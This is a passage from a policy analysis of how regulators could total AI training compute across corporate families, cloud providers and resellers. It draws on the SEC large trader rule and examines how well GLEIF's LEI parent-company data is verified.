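Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. xAI, which develops the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. All four tests put these developers in the same family as their owners. Accounting for their compute is still difficult after that, because both groups use or rent out large amounts of compute unrelated to their own AI models.

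Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range from 1 million to 2.5 million. Google's total capacity was about two and a half times the central estimate. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and also runs Gemini models for companies. The rest also supports work such as recommendation systems. The range is wide because outsiders know little about how Google divides its chips, and a complete list of Alphabet's subsidiaries wouldn't narrow it.

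SpaceX is a stranger case because it rents capacity to rivals of its own AI developer. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

At the speed and utilisation in the European Commission's H100 example, Colossus 1 could carry out 10^26 operations in about eight days. If a regulator assigned this compute to the owner of the chips, it might conclude that xAI had trained a frontier model when Anthropic had trained it. If both companies counted the compute, the regulator's total would be too high. The sensible rule is to assign rented compute to whoever uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows this rule by excluding compute that a developer's parent rents to other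 companies.

A control test could extend the xAI family beyond SpaceX. Musk also leads the carmaker Tesla, which trains AI models for driving. If a regulator decided that he controlled Tesla in fact, the family total would include Tesla's compute. That might be right if the two companies trained a model together, but otherwise it would add compute for driving models to a count meant for Grok. Control would also be harder to determine for Tesla, a public company with many other shareholders, than for a firm that D's founder owns outright.

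### Partners with only a contract

Companies can work closely together without owning any part of each other. A fixed-share test does not cover their contracts, and the other three tests cover them only in special cases, such as when a contract gives one company a dominant influence over the other. An ordinary agreement to train a model together would not be enough to make them one family.

Commercial ties can grow while ownership shrinks, as they have between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and $10 billion in the following quarter, Infobae reports. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) gives the same quarterly figure and puts it at about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI has committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, although it can also use other providers. Over the same period, Microsoft's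 stake in OpenAI fell below 25%.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are not enough reason to count Microsoft as part of OpenAI's family. The payments include both cloud services and a share of OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft doesn't publish the split. A test based on contract size would also include every large cloud provider, since Epoch AI says that cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. If OpenAI counts the compute it rents, the owner's other chips are irrelevant to its total.

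The contracts that matter for a training threshold are those under which another company does part of the work, such as training an early version of the model, producing synthetic data for it or carrying out the reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI similarly had to decide whether to count compute that other companies use to run a developer's models. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and this may take up to about 25% as much compute as OpenAI's own capacity. Epoch AI excluded this compute because OpenAI didn't pay for it, but included the equivalent for Anthropic, around 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic does pay. Epoch AI also notes that a developer may have no operational control over such compute and so be unable to move the chips to research.

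This compute runs finished models, so it would not count towards a training threshold. But who pays for the compute and who can decide what it does would also make a reasonable test for training partners. If D paid for the joint venture's part of the training or gave the instructions for it, D should count all 4 × 10^25 operations, whether it owned 30% of the joint venture or none of it. The test would need a contract or payment record as evidence, which is harder to obtain than a share register but more relevant to the model.

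### The test for each position

Supporters of a shared identifier would most likely choose accounting consolidation, because the LEI system already records it and a program can use those records without anyone interpreting a shareholder agreement. For Developer D, consolidation would give 8 × 10^25 and miss the model. The LEI committee could add a relationship type for common control, but issuers would then have to judge who controls a company, which the committee set out to avoid.

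Cloud providers would probably prefer a fixed ownership threshold, because their staff can read a percentage from a company's documents and banks already apply the 25% test to their own customers. But the usual test covers only people who are owners, so it can miss links that the 25% column in the example includes. D's founder owns 70% of D, which gives the founder indirect stakes of 42% in the subsidiary and 21% in the joint venture. A provider that multiplied stakes this way would not list the founder as an owner of the joint venture, and grouping customers by shared owner would give 1.1 × 10^26, the same as the control test. To link the joint venture to D, the provider would also have to record companies that own at least 25%.

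Proposals that place a legal duty on the developer can use control more easily, because the developer has the shareholder agreements and knows who appoints its board. Casper and colleagues would also include formal partners, so a contract would bring in the joint venture even though D doesn't control it. The reported total would then be the full 1.5 × 10^26 if D reports honestly. However, "control" and "partner" are both open to argument, and the developer's lawyers will interpret them first.

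Control seems the best default for deciding which companies' compute to add together, with rented chips counted toward whoever uses them. This rule includes companies that share a founder and avoids adding a minority investor's whole cloud business. A 25% stake or a contract for training work could prompt the regulator to ask what the other company contributed to the model, but wouldn't automatically add any compute. In D's case, the regulator would start with 1.1 × 10^26, already above California's threshold, and would find the missing 4 × 10^25 by asking about the joint venture.

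## Who adds up the compute across providers

Even after a regulator has chosen an ownership test and buyers have a shared code, the records of their purchases are still spread across the billing systems of competing cloud companies. Someone has to collect the figures, remove duplicates and add up the rest. That could be the developer, the providers acting together, or a regulator that receives records from all the providers. Any of them would need the records to be compatible.

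### Fields in a compute record

A provider could produce one record per customer, project and month, with these fields:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Customer code | Links the customer's purchases from different providers |
| Provider code, and the code of any company the provider rented the chips from | Shows resales |
| Start and end dates | Place the work before or after a change of owner |
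| Chip type and chip-hours | Give the raw measurement |
| Estimated operations, with the assumed utilisation | Allow comparison with a threshold |
| Project label | Separates one model's training from other work |
| Version of the family tree | Shows which parent the customer had at the time |

The record needs both chip-hours and operations because providers may convert one into the other differently. If one provider assumes 34% utilisation and another 50%, the second will report 47% more operations for the same chip-hours. A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 989 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 chip in one format and 1,513 trillion in a less precise one. A provider that can't see its customer's code may not know which speed applies. With the chip-hours, a regulator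 can redo every conversion using the same assumptions.

Monthly averages should be detailed enough. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), says that some hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every 30 minutes, so logs for each chip would be unwieldy. It suggests that regulators instead accept the average number of chips, their average utilisation and the total running time.

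The developer has to supply the project label. It could be a random code whose meaning only the developer and the regulator know, so the provider wouldn't learn which model it was hosting. But chip-level measurements can't separate jobs that share the same chips. The JRC study notes that a developer might have to run the work being counted on separate machines, which could slow communication between machines.

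### Two clouds, a reseller and a sale

Suppose a developer trains one model from January to June. On 1 April its owner, Parent 1, sells it to Parent 2. The developer rents chips from Cloud A throughout, and from April it also rents from an independent reseller, which gets its chips from Cloud B. It uses some of Cloud A's chips to run an older model for customers. A regulator would receive five records, with operations in units of 10^25:

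| Seller | Buyer | Dates | Use | Operations | Buyer's parent at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | Developer | January–March | New model | 4 | Parent 1 |
| Cloud A | Developer | April–June | New model | 3 | Parent 2 |
| Cloud A | Developer | April–June | Serving customers | 2 | Parent 2 |
| Cloud B | Reseller | April–June | Resale | 4 | None |
| Reseller | Developer | April–June | New model | 4 | Parent 2 |

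The five records add up to 1.7 × 10^26 operations, but the chips performed only 1.3 × 10^26, because Cloud B and the reseller both reported the same work. In practice, Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and resells it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

The simplest fix is to count only the last sale in the chain. The regulator would still want Cloud B's record to check the reseller's reports. If the reseller bought 4 × 10^25 operations and reported selling only 1 × 10^25, it may have used the rest itself, left chips idle or failed to report a customer.

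The sale of the developer is harder to handle. If the regulator used July's family tree for the whole period, it would assign all 1.3 × 10^26 operations to Parent 2, including those from before the purchase. If it used January's tree, it would assign them all to Parent 1. If it used the tree that applied on each date, it would assign 4 × 10^25 to Parent 1 and 9 × 10^25 to Parent 2.

That split is correct, but both families are now below California's threshold of 10^26, even though the model took 1.1 × 10^26. A regulator therefore needs two totals with different rules. The family total should assign compute to whichever parent owned the developer on each date, while the model total should include all compute with the project label, regardless of any sale. Without labels, the regulator could still add up everything under the developer's own code, which doesn't change with its owner. That gives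 1.3 × 10^26, which is too high but would at least prompt the regulator to ask about it. If Parent 2 moved the project to another subsidiary in April, only the label would connect the compute used before and after the move.

The tree should also store the date each change of ownership took effect and the date the regulator learned of it. A company may not update its LEI record until its next annual renewal, so the regulator could assign compute to the wrong parent for months. With both dates, it could correct the old totals and explain why they had changed.

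### How much compute goes into final training

In the example, most of the developer's compute went into one model. At real AI companies, the proportion seems to be much smaller. Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, with all compute spending on research and development (R&D):

| Company | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
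|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. About 40% of MiniMax's training figure comes from an uncertain estimate for one video model, and without it the company's share falls to around 12%.

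R&D spending also leaves out the cost of serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on this in 2024. With that cost included, final training runs took only about 7% of the company's compute spending. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025.

These estimates are fairly rough. The OpenAI totals come from press reports on investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. The figures measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of operations was probably higher than their share of spending. Provider records that assumed the same utilisation for all work would also understate that share.

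Even so, a customer's total is a very loose upper bound on the compute used to train any one model. If a developer divided its chip-hours the way OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, it would have bought about 1.4 × 10^27 operations by the time its final runs added up to 10^26, and those runs might have produced several models. Some of the other compute may also count toward a model's total, since the Commission's guidelines include compute for synthetic data.

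Changes in total compute can also mislead. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. A regulator that saw only total purchases could easily have concluded that GPT-5 had the larger final run.

### The developer's own report

Besides knowing what each job was for, the developer can report before training starts, while a provider's usage records arrive afterwards.

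*Training Compute Thresholds*, which doesn't represent the Commission's position, recommends that the developer send a first notice once it has decided how much compute to allocate. The study's summary puts this at three to four weeks before training, but a later table gives a range of a few days to two weeks. The developer would send a fuller report after training and another when the model was final.

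The first notice would describe the chips for each phase of training, their expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest likely running times. If it also named the company buying each block of compute, a regulator could later check these expected purchases against providers' records.

To check the developer's total, the study would require two estimates, one based on hardware and the other on the size of the model and its training data. Its example of evidence that a developer had broken the rules is a more than tenfold difference between the two, but that is too large a gap to require when looking for missing affiliates. If the group with three subsidiaries left two of them out of its hardware figure, the gap would be only threefold. Since the study says the two methods normally agree within a factor of two, a regulator should ask about any larger gap. The study acknowledges that this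 comparison can't detect fraud, because a developer could falsify both estimates to match.

### Exchange among providers

Providers could instead pool their records. In the three-subsidiary example, each provider would report 4 × 10^25 operations under the same ultimate parent, and together they would calculate the total of 1.2 × 10^26 without relying on the developer.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to providers sharing this data with each other. Authorities in the US and the EU can treat an exchange of detailed, current sales data between rivals as illegal, even if the companies never discuss prices. A list of who buys how many chips from whom is among the most sensitive data of this kind, because each provider could use it to see which customers to pursue and how much capacity its rivals had left.

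Many of these providers also compete with their customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud companies, all have divisions that work on large AI models, according to Epoch AI. If Google saw how many chips OpenAI had booked with Microsoft, it might be able to guess when OpenAI's next model was due. According to the JRC study, cloud companies will probably resist measures that could compromise their customers' confidentiality.

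Lawmakers could let providers share limited information about their customers. US banks that register with FinCEN may share information about suspected money laundering, and the law protects them from being sued for it. But that sharing is limited to suspicions about particular customers, and compute accounting would need routine figures on ordinary customers. A neutral clearing house could collect the figures and tell providers only that a customer's corporate family had passed a threshold. The clearing house would then be doing most of a regulator's job, so sending the records to the regulator would be simpler.

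### A regulator that sees every record

If providers report to a regulator, none of them has to see another's customers. The regulator can use one corporate family tree, remove resales and apply the same utilisation assumptions to every provider. It could also limit the work by collecting only records above a fairly low minimum. The main risk is that one database would list the compute purchases of every leading developer, which would make it an obvious target for spies.

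In Europe, the larger difficulty is legal. *Training Compute Thresholds* says the AI Act lets the Commission request information from model developers, but it finds no clear authority to demand data from cloud companies. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or get help from other governments.

The study therefore suggests a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance. This also eases the confidentiality problem, because the developer has agreed to the disclosure. It should work well for checking a total that a developer has already reported, but it would do little to find a purchase the developer left out, because the developer is unlikely to request that record.

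The number of records the regulator handles depends on the threshold. The study recommends raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations so the authority can concentrate on a manageable number of models. That might make sense for evaluating models, but purchase records, like customer checks, would have to start at a much lower threshold.

### Hardware that appears on no cloud bill

Cloud records work best for developers that rent most of their compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division mainly use chips that their parent companies own, and xAI owned most of its compute before it joined SpaceX. For these developers, the company that owns the chips would have to file a record naming its own AI division as the customer.

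The records must also state whether they describe the owners or the users of compute. Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for the two. Its user data lists OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, under OpenAI, but its owner data assigns almost all of it to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. A regulator that added the two datasets together would count those chips twice. An outside investor or a special-purpose company may also own part of a data centre that one AI company uses. A record that names the user attributes the compute to the right developer regardless of who financed the building.

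A regulator can find large private clusters without usage records. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests building a register from public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and from mandatory reports by cluster owners and chip sellers. It treats satellite images and energy monitoring as a last resort for companies under suspicion.

The study's model for mandatory reports is the 2023 US order, since revoked, which covered clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 50% utilisation, a cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days. A company with a quarter as many chips would have nothing to report, yet it could complete the same run in about three months. Compute accounting would need a much lower threshold.

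### The large trader rule

The closest working precedent comes from the US stock market, where a large investor may trade through many brokers and no broker sees all of its trades. Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set up a reporting system in 1990, after market falls in 1987 and 1989. The SEC proposed versions in 1991 and 1994 but adopted neither. It adopted Rule 13h-1 in 2011, a year after US share prices plunged and recovered within a day.

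The SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011) explains that the agency could already request trading records from brokers, but the records didn't give the time of each trade or identify the trader in the same way at every broker. The new rule added both fields to the existing system. A compute regulator could similarly have cloud companies add a customer code and project label to the billing records they already keep.

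The rule applies to anyone whose trades reach $20 million or two million shares in a day, or ten times either amount in a month. It works in four steps:

1. The trader registers with the SEC, normally within ten days of reaching the limit, and updates its details at least once a year.
2. The SEC gives it one identification number.
3. The trader gives the number to every broker it uses and lists the accounts that the number covers.
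4. Each broker attaches the number to the trader's records, has them ready by the next morning and sends them to the SEC on request.

The SEC doesn't publish the registrations. The daily threshold for registering was about 0.01% of market volume, so traders had to register long before any of them dominated the market.

Registration is mainly the parent company's job. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) defines control as the power to direct a company's management, and presumes that anyone with 25% or more of the votes has it. In one of the SEC's examples, a broker owns 33% of a trading firm and no other investor owns 25% or more, so the firm's trades carry the broker's number. When a commenter objected that such firms might refuse to cooperate, the SEC replied that a 25% owner should have enough influence, and that the SEC could give the number to the firm's brokers itself if necessary.

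Some companies worried that a parent would have to remove the barriers that keep its subsidiaries' trading separate. The SEC answered that each subsidiary need only send the parent its total, without naming the shares it had traded. A parent can also add suffixes to its number to distinguish its subsidiaries. Both ideas would suit AI developers, whose subsidiaries could report their operations to the parent without revealing what they were training.

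The rule forbids traders from dividing activity among accounts to avoid registering. Brokers have a limited duty to watch for people who should have registered. If a broker knows or has reason to know that a customer is an unregistered large trader, it must record the customer's name, address and tax number. A broker that follows the SEC's standard procedure also tells the customer about the duty to register. The broker doesn't have to stop trading for the customer, and it only has to consider trades that pass through its own books.

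### Results and differences

There is little evidence on how well the rule works. The SEC believes it has made large traders' data easier to obtain, but an agency is likely to favor its own rule. The rule is still in use, and *The Large Trader Rule* (Daniel 2026) explains to clients of the broker Charles Schwab how to comply.

*Large Trader Reporting*, from FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, reports that examiners found firms that had no written procedures for the rule, did not look for unregistered large traders, or left the identification number off reports to the SEC. FINRA doesn't say how common these failures were. The missing numbers are the most worrying for compute accounting, because a record without its code is left out of the corporate family's total even if the customer has done everything right. There appears to be no public estimate of how many large traders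 never register.

Because brokers' monitoring is limited, a trader who does $8 million of business a day with each of three brokers has passed the registration threshold without any broker having reason to know it. The three cloud providers with 4 × 10^25 operations each are in the same position as these brokers. The trader is breaking the law by not registering, but the SEC has to discover this itself, and the trades carry no common number to help it.

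Compute also differs from shares in ways that make the regulator's job harder. Brokers can count shares exactly, while providers have to estimate operations. The SEC's limits reset each day and each month, but a training run typically takes two to six months, so a compute total has to accumulate until the model is finished. Investors also need a broker to trade listed shares, whereas a developer can buy its own chips or rent them abroad. The rule requires brokers that are large traders to keep records of their own trades, which is a useful precedent for cloud companies with AI divisions, but it offers no precedent for a developer with a private data centre and no outside customers.

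A compute version would probably work best with a registration level far below the legal threshold, such as 2 × 10^25 operations bought or used by a family. Registering would bring no safety duties, so a developer would have less reason to avoid it. Providers would add each large customer's family code to its records and send the records to the regulator, which would compare them with the developer's own total.

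## How much reported ownership has been verified

Adding up compute across subsidiaries depends on companies reporting the right parents and on someone checking those reports. Most of the evidence on both comes from GLEIF, which publishes monthly and quarterly figures on LEI records. When a company names a parent, the LEI issuer checks it fairly carefully. But issuers don't have to check a company's statement that it has no parent, which is what most companies report.

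### How an issuer checks a parent

Subsidiaries report their parents, rather than the other way round. A parent can file on a subsidiary's behalf, but under GLEIF's *State Transition and Validation Rules for Common Data File formats* (2025), the rulebook for issuers, nobody can report a subsidiary that has no LEI. If one of the three subsidiaries in the earlier example had never registered, it would not appear in the LEI data.

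When a subsidiary names a parent, the issuer has to confirm that the relationship exists and that the LEI given for the parent belongs to the company in the supporting documents. It also checks that the parent is still active. It repeats these checks each time the subsidiary renews its record, but doesn't have to check the parent's own details unless it also manages the parent's record.

Issuers can confirm a link only from original documents. The best are consolidated financial statements and filings with a securities regulator or bank supervisor, but issuers can also use contracts, other official documents and the papers behind consolidated accounts. They can't use commercial databases compiled from other sources, such as a Dun & Bradstreet family tree, even if the information is right.

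The issuer then gives the link one of three grades:

| Grade | Evidence for the parent link |
|---|---|
| Fully corroborated | Accounts, auditor-confirmed papers or regulatory filings that establish the consolidation and name both companies |
| Partially corroborated | Official documents that make consolidation likely, such as a filing that defines "parent" differently, or a contract for a change too recent to appear in the accounts |
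| Entity-supplied only | Official documents that would have earned one of the other grades, except that the public usually can't see them |

To receive the third grade, a company must give the issuer official documents, but outsiders can't look them up. The grade's name is misleading because it suggests that the issuer took the company's word. Private companies in the US generally don't publish their accounts, so an AI laboratory could easily receive this grade even if it were completely honest. A regulator with the power to request documents could ask for the same papers, so the grade is only a minor problem for compute accounting.

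### Companies that report no parent

The rules are much looser for a company that reports an exception instead of a parent. The issuer publishes the company's reason as given and has no duty to check whether it is true. The issuer has to respond only if someone challenges the company's claim to have no parent.

Automated checks catch some mistakes. Three of the exceptions ("natural persons", "non-consolidating" and "no known person") mean no company consolidates the entity in its accounts, so an entity must use one of these reasons for both parents or for neither. For example, it can't name a direct parent and then report "no known person" for the ultimate parent.

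GLEIF also checks that a reported ultimate parent has no parent of its own. If a subsidiary names Company X as its ultimate parent, but X's own record names Company Y as X's parent, GLEIF assigns an error to the issuers of both records. Manolova says that since November 2025 GLEIF has also tested for parents whose legal form would prevent them from consolidating another company.

But these checks can verify almost nothing about a company that reports no parent. Suppose two of the three subsidiaries name the same ultimate parent and the third reports "no known person" twice. The third record contradicts nothing, so it passes, and the group's total compute stays hidden.

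The policy conformity flag doesn't show how much reported ownership has been verified either. GLEIF introduced it in April 2024 to mark whether each LEI record meets the ROC's policies. A company meets the policy on parents if it names them or gives an acceptable reason for not naming them. One that keeps its parent confidential can therefore get the same flag as one that names it. Manolova reports that conformity rose from 87.97% at launch to 89.62% in October 2025.

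It is unclear which total those percentages are based on. According to RapidLEI's *LEI Statistics*, a page from an LEI issuer, a record also has to be current to get the flag. Well over a third of records have lapsed, so GLEIF presumably calculated the percentages for a smaller group of records. A cloud provider could use the flag to spot customers with unfinished paperwork, but would still have to ask who owns those customers.

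### Figures for the second quarter of 2026

By the end of June 2026, about 3.23 million entities had reported on their parents, which GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) gives as 99% of all LEI holders. That sounds almost complete, but an exception counts as a report. Only 4% of entities had named a direct parent with an LEI:

| Answer | Direct parent | Ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|
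| Parent with an LEI | 4% | 4% |
| Parent without an LEI | 4% | 4% |
| No parent under the definition | 89% | 88% |
| Not public | 3% | 4% |

For the parents that have LEIs, GLEIF also gives the grades of the links:

| Grade of link | Direct parent | Ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|
| Fully corroborated | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Partially corroborated | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Entity-supplied only | 42.6% | 41.7% |

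"No parent" is often the true answer, so the 89% is not a measure of evasion. Many LEI holders are independent companies or investment funds that needed the code to trade, and a company whose founder owns it directly has no parent under the accounting definition. Some of the answers are surely wrong, but issuers don't have to check them, so the figures don't show how many.

A regulator would find it more useful to know how often it could identify the parent of a company that has one. About 11% of entities named a direct parent, said that their parent had no LEI, or kept the relationship confidential. Only around a third of these gave a parent with an LEI, which a program needs to group companies automatically. About half of those links were fully corroborated, which gives the regulator a fully corroborated link for roughly one in five companies that acknowledge a parent. This rough estimate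 uses rounded percentages and leaves out companies that wrongly report no parent.

The recorded corporate groups are also small. GLEIF counts about 38,600 ultimate parents with LEIs, and about 61% of them appear in only one subsidiary's record. Some of these groups may consist of only two companies. Others probably have more subsidiaries that never needed an LEI, and a regulator could not use the data to link those to the registered subsidiary.

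These percentages cover all users of the LEI system, most of whom will never train a large AI model. If a compute rule required large buyers and their affiliates to register and name their parents, the records for those groups could be much better than average, because issuers would have perhaps a few dozen corporate families to examine instead of millions of entities.

### Lapsed records

Even a parent link that an issuer has checked can go out of date. In August 2026, about 35% of LEI records (1,195,418 of about 3.4 million) had lapsed, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026). Many of these records may still be correct, but they might not show a new owner.

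Renewal rates vary widely between countries. In the second quarter, GLEIF put the renewal rate at 89.8% in Japan, 82.1% in Finland and 57.1% overall. China had a non-renewal rate of 97.8%, so hardly any of its roughly 101,000 LEIs had an up-to-date check. Non-renewal was also high in Belize (79.6%), Russia (71.4%) and Seychelles (68.7%).

China's figure is a particular problem because one of the original reasons for checking cloud customers was to find Chinese companies that rent advanced chips. If a Chinese company rents chips through a foreign subsidiary, the subsidiary's record should name the parent and may be current. But an issuer can accept a parent whose own LEI has lapsed, so a regulator that followed the link could find a parent record that nobody had checked for years.

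A compute law could deal with most of this by requiring a current LEI when a customer signs a large contract and again before a long training run. But that would not help with old purchases if the owner changed while the record was out of date and nobody filled in the optional relationship dates.

### A quality score of 99.99

GLEIF gave its data an average quality score of 99.99 for August 2026 and counted nearly 1.2 million lapsed records that same month. The score measures whether records follow the system's rules, and a record can follow all of them and still be out of date or false.

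The score comes from automated checks, which GLEIF groups under 12 criteria such as accuracy, completeness and currency. One check applies when an issuer has confirmed a parent link using a regulatory filing. GLEIF's published condition requires only that the record contain a reference to the filing. The check doesn't open the document, so a reference to the wrong filing would pass.

The two checks for "currency" averaged one failure in August, so a lapsed record evidently doesn't count as a failure. That is reasonable for testing issuers, who must mark an overdue record as lapsed but can't force the company to renew it. But the checks don't measure how many records are up to date, and a regulator who read the score as "99.99% accurate" would be badly mistaken.

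The measure of complete parent information has a similar problem. In August, about 3.21 million records, or 94%, counted as complete, but only 141,155 had at least one parent link, a count that includes links between branches and their head offices. Manolova describes complete records as having a "complete and verified" set of parent details. That seems too generous, since most of these records contain exceptions that issuers don't have to verify.

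GLEIF's grades for issuers are worse than the average score suggests. Only 22 of the 40 issuers reached "expected quality" in August, and two were graded "insufficient". *The AI & LEI Synergy*, GLEIF's infographic about its plans for AI, reports that 85% of survey respondents rated the parent data as good or very high quality. Users can notice obvious mistakes, but they can't easily tell when a company has left out a parent.

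GLEIF's system for challenging records is the closest thing to an outside test. Anyone with some proof can submit a challenge, which GLEIF passes to the issuer, and the issuer and the company decide whether to change the record. In August, issuers closed 3,990 challenges and updated records in response to 2,750 of them, or 69%. (The figure in the text of the monthly report, around 80%, doesn't match the report's table.) The average challenge took five days.

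This total isn't an error rate, because people challenge records that already look wrong and because it covers every kind of data, including names and addresses. A compute regulator could still use the system to challenge the records of large buyers that report no parent, and the issuer would then have to respond. However, the issuer settles the matter with the company whose answer is in doubt, so the regulator would need its own documents.

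To measure the error rate properly, somebody would have to take a random sample of companies that report no parent and look for them in other companies' accounts. GLEIF doesn't appear to have published such a study.

### OpenAI and Amazon in the LEI data

Public LEI records exist for some of the companies that develop AI models or supply compute. The table shows what copies from 2025 and 2026 gave for five of them:

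| Company | Direct parent | Ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Services International LLC | Amazon.com, Inc. | Amazon.com, Inc. |
| Amazon Digital UK Limited | Not public | Amazon.com, Inc. |
| OpenAI Ireland Limited | No known person | No known person |
| OAI International, Inc. | No known person | No known person |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | None shown | None shown |

The Amazon companies would be easy to group. *AMAZON SERVICES INTERNATIONAL LLC* lists Amazon.com as both its direct and ultimate parent. *Amazon Digital UK Limited* has a confidential direct parent, but a program that groups companies by ultimate parent would still put the two in the same family.

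The program described earlier would treat two OpenAI companies as unrelated. LEI Register's *OPENAI IRELAND LIMITED* and *OAI INTERNATIONAL, INC* both list "no known person" for each parent, even though the second company's record includes OpenAI, L.L.C. as another name. The program would accept these entries and use each company's own LEI as its family code. If the two companies rented chips from different providers, it would not add their compute together.

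"No known person" usually means that ownership is too widely spread for anyone to control the company, which would be surprising for a private Irish company with OpenAI's name. But the LEI definition of a parent covers only those that consolidate the company in their accounts, and the record doesn't show whether an OpenAI company does so. The answers could be mistakes, or they could reflect an unusual group structure.

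The LEI record still helps because it gives OpenAI Ireland's number in the Irish company register, 737350. Irish companies file lists of their shareholders, so a regulator could use the number to find out who owns the shares, then ask OpenAI whether that owner consolidates the company. A safer version of the program would make these checks for any large buyer that reports "no known person" or "natural persons", and would leave the buyer's corporate family unresolved until someone had seen the evidence.

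All five companies have the grade "fully corroborated", which on these websites describes the company's own details, such as its name and address. Manolova explains that the grade means the issuer has confirmed all of these details against public sources. The websites don't display the grade of a parent link, which is in a separate relationship record. So the Amazon pages show that the companies named Amazon.com as a parent, but not how well the issuer could verify the link. In the second quarter, 87.9% of all LEI records had fully corroborated company details, compared with just over half of the links to parents.

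OAI International's name ends in "Inc.", but its record lists it as a limited liability company. This may be left over from its other name, OpenAI, L.L.C.

Copies of GLEIF records on commercial websites can add errors. *OPENAI OPCO, LLC*, from February 2026, shows neither ownership data nor whether the company reported an exception. It also labels the Delaware register as Brazilian. A regulator should use GLEIF's own files, which include the exceptions and the grade of each link.

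A name search can also return the wrong entity. A search for Anthropic can turn up the *Anthropic AI Lab Ecosystem ETF*, an investment fund with an address at Harbor Capital Advisors in Chicago. Anthropic may have its own LEI under its full legal name. A careless match could attach the fund's LEI to a customer record, and that LEI would still pass the check-digit test.

### Extracting subsidiaries from annual reports

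Companies have probably already published many of the missing links. GLEIF has run a pilot that uses large language models to look for them in annual reports. The models list each company's subsidiaries and refine the list in several stages of validation. Manolova reports that the models found about as many entities as manual reviewers and often found subsidiaries the reviewers had missed. She expects combining the two methods to give the best coverage.

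This could be an improvement because it starts from the parent. A subsidiary that had wrongly reported no parent, or had no LEI, could still appear in the parent's annual report. GLEIF also hopes that AI will find ownership links in footnotes and let it monitor records continuously instead of relying on periodic samples.

But a model could find a similar number of companies without finding the same ones, or the right ones. Manolova doesn't report how many of the extra subsidiaries were real or how many the models missed. A model might list a joint venture or a company the group had already sold, which would add an unrelated buyer's compute to a family's total. The regulator would therefore want a person to check the list before using it.

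Some annual reports also contain very little to extract. Alphabet's *Subsidiaries of the Registrant* (2026), an exhibit to its annual report, lists just three companies: Google LLC, XXVI Holdings Inc. and Alphabet Capital US LLC. Alphabet leaves out subsidiaries that would not be significant even if treated together as one company. Google DeepMind's British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, isn't listed, so even a model that read the exhibit perfectly would miss it. The method should work better for British groups, which must list all their subsidiaries in their accounts.

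A subsidiary's financial significance is a poor guide to how much compute it uses. One set up to rent chips might have no sales and few assets, yet rent enough compute to take a model past a legal threshold. An AI developer would have to name such subsidiaries itself, ideally along with each provider they rent from.

### Registers of the people behind companies

When a founder directly owns two companies, neither parent records nor annual reports are likely to connect them. Beneficial-ownership registers could, because they record people. Open Ownership's *Updating our mapping of GLEIF data to BODS* describes converting LEI data into a format for such registers. Where a company had reported "natural persons", Open Ownership had to enter an anonymous owner. If one founder owned three companies, the converted data would list three anonymous people without showing that they were the same person.

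The US has largely given up its attempt at a national register of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required many companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the US. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, and they don't have to name owners who are US persons. No later rule is known to have restored the requirement for US companies.

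A group could therefore set up a new Delaware company to rent chips without telling FinCEN who owns it. Even the original rule would have been of limited help, because it exempted listed companies, many large businesses and most of their wholly owned subsidiaries. The database was also never public, so an AI regulator would have needed legal access to it.

In the EU, the main dispute has been about who can see the registers. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened them to the general public, because the court found that it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Several countries then closed their registers to the public. A directive adopted in 2024 gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to put most of the access rules into national law.

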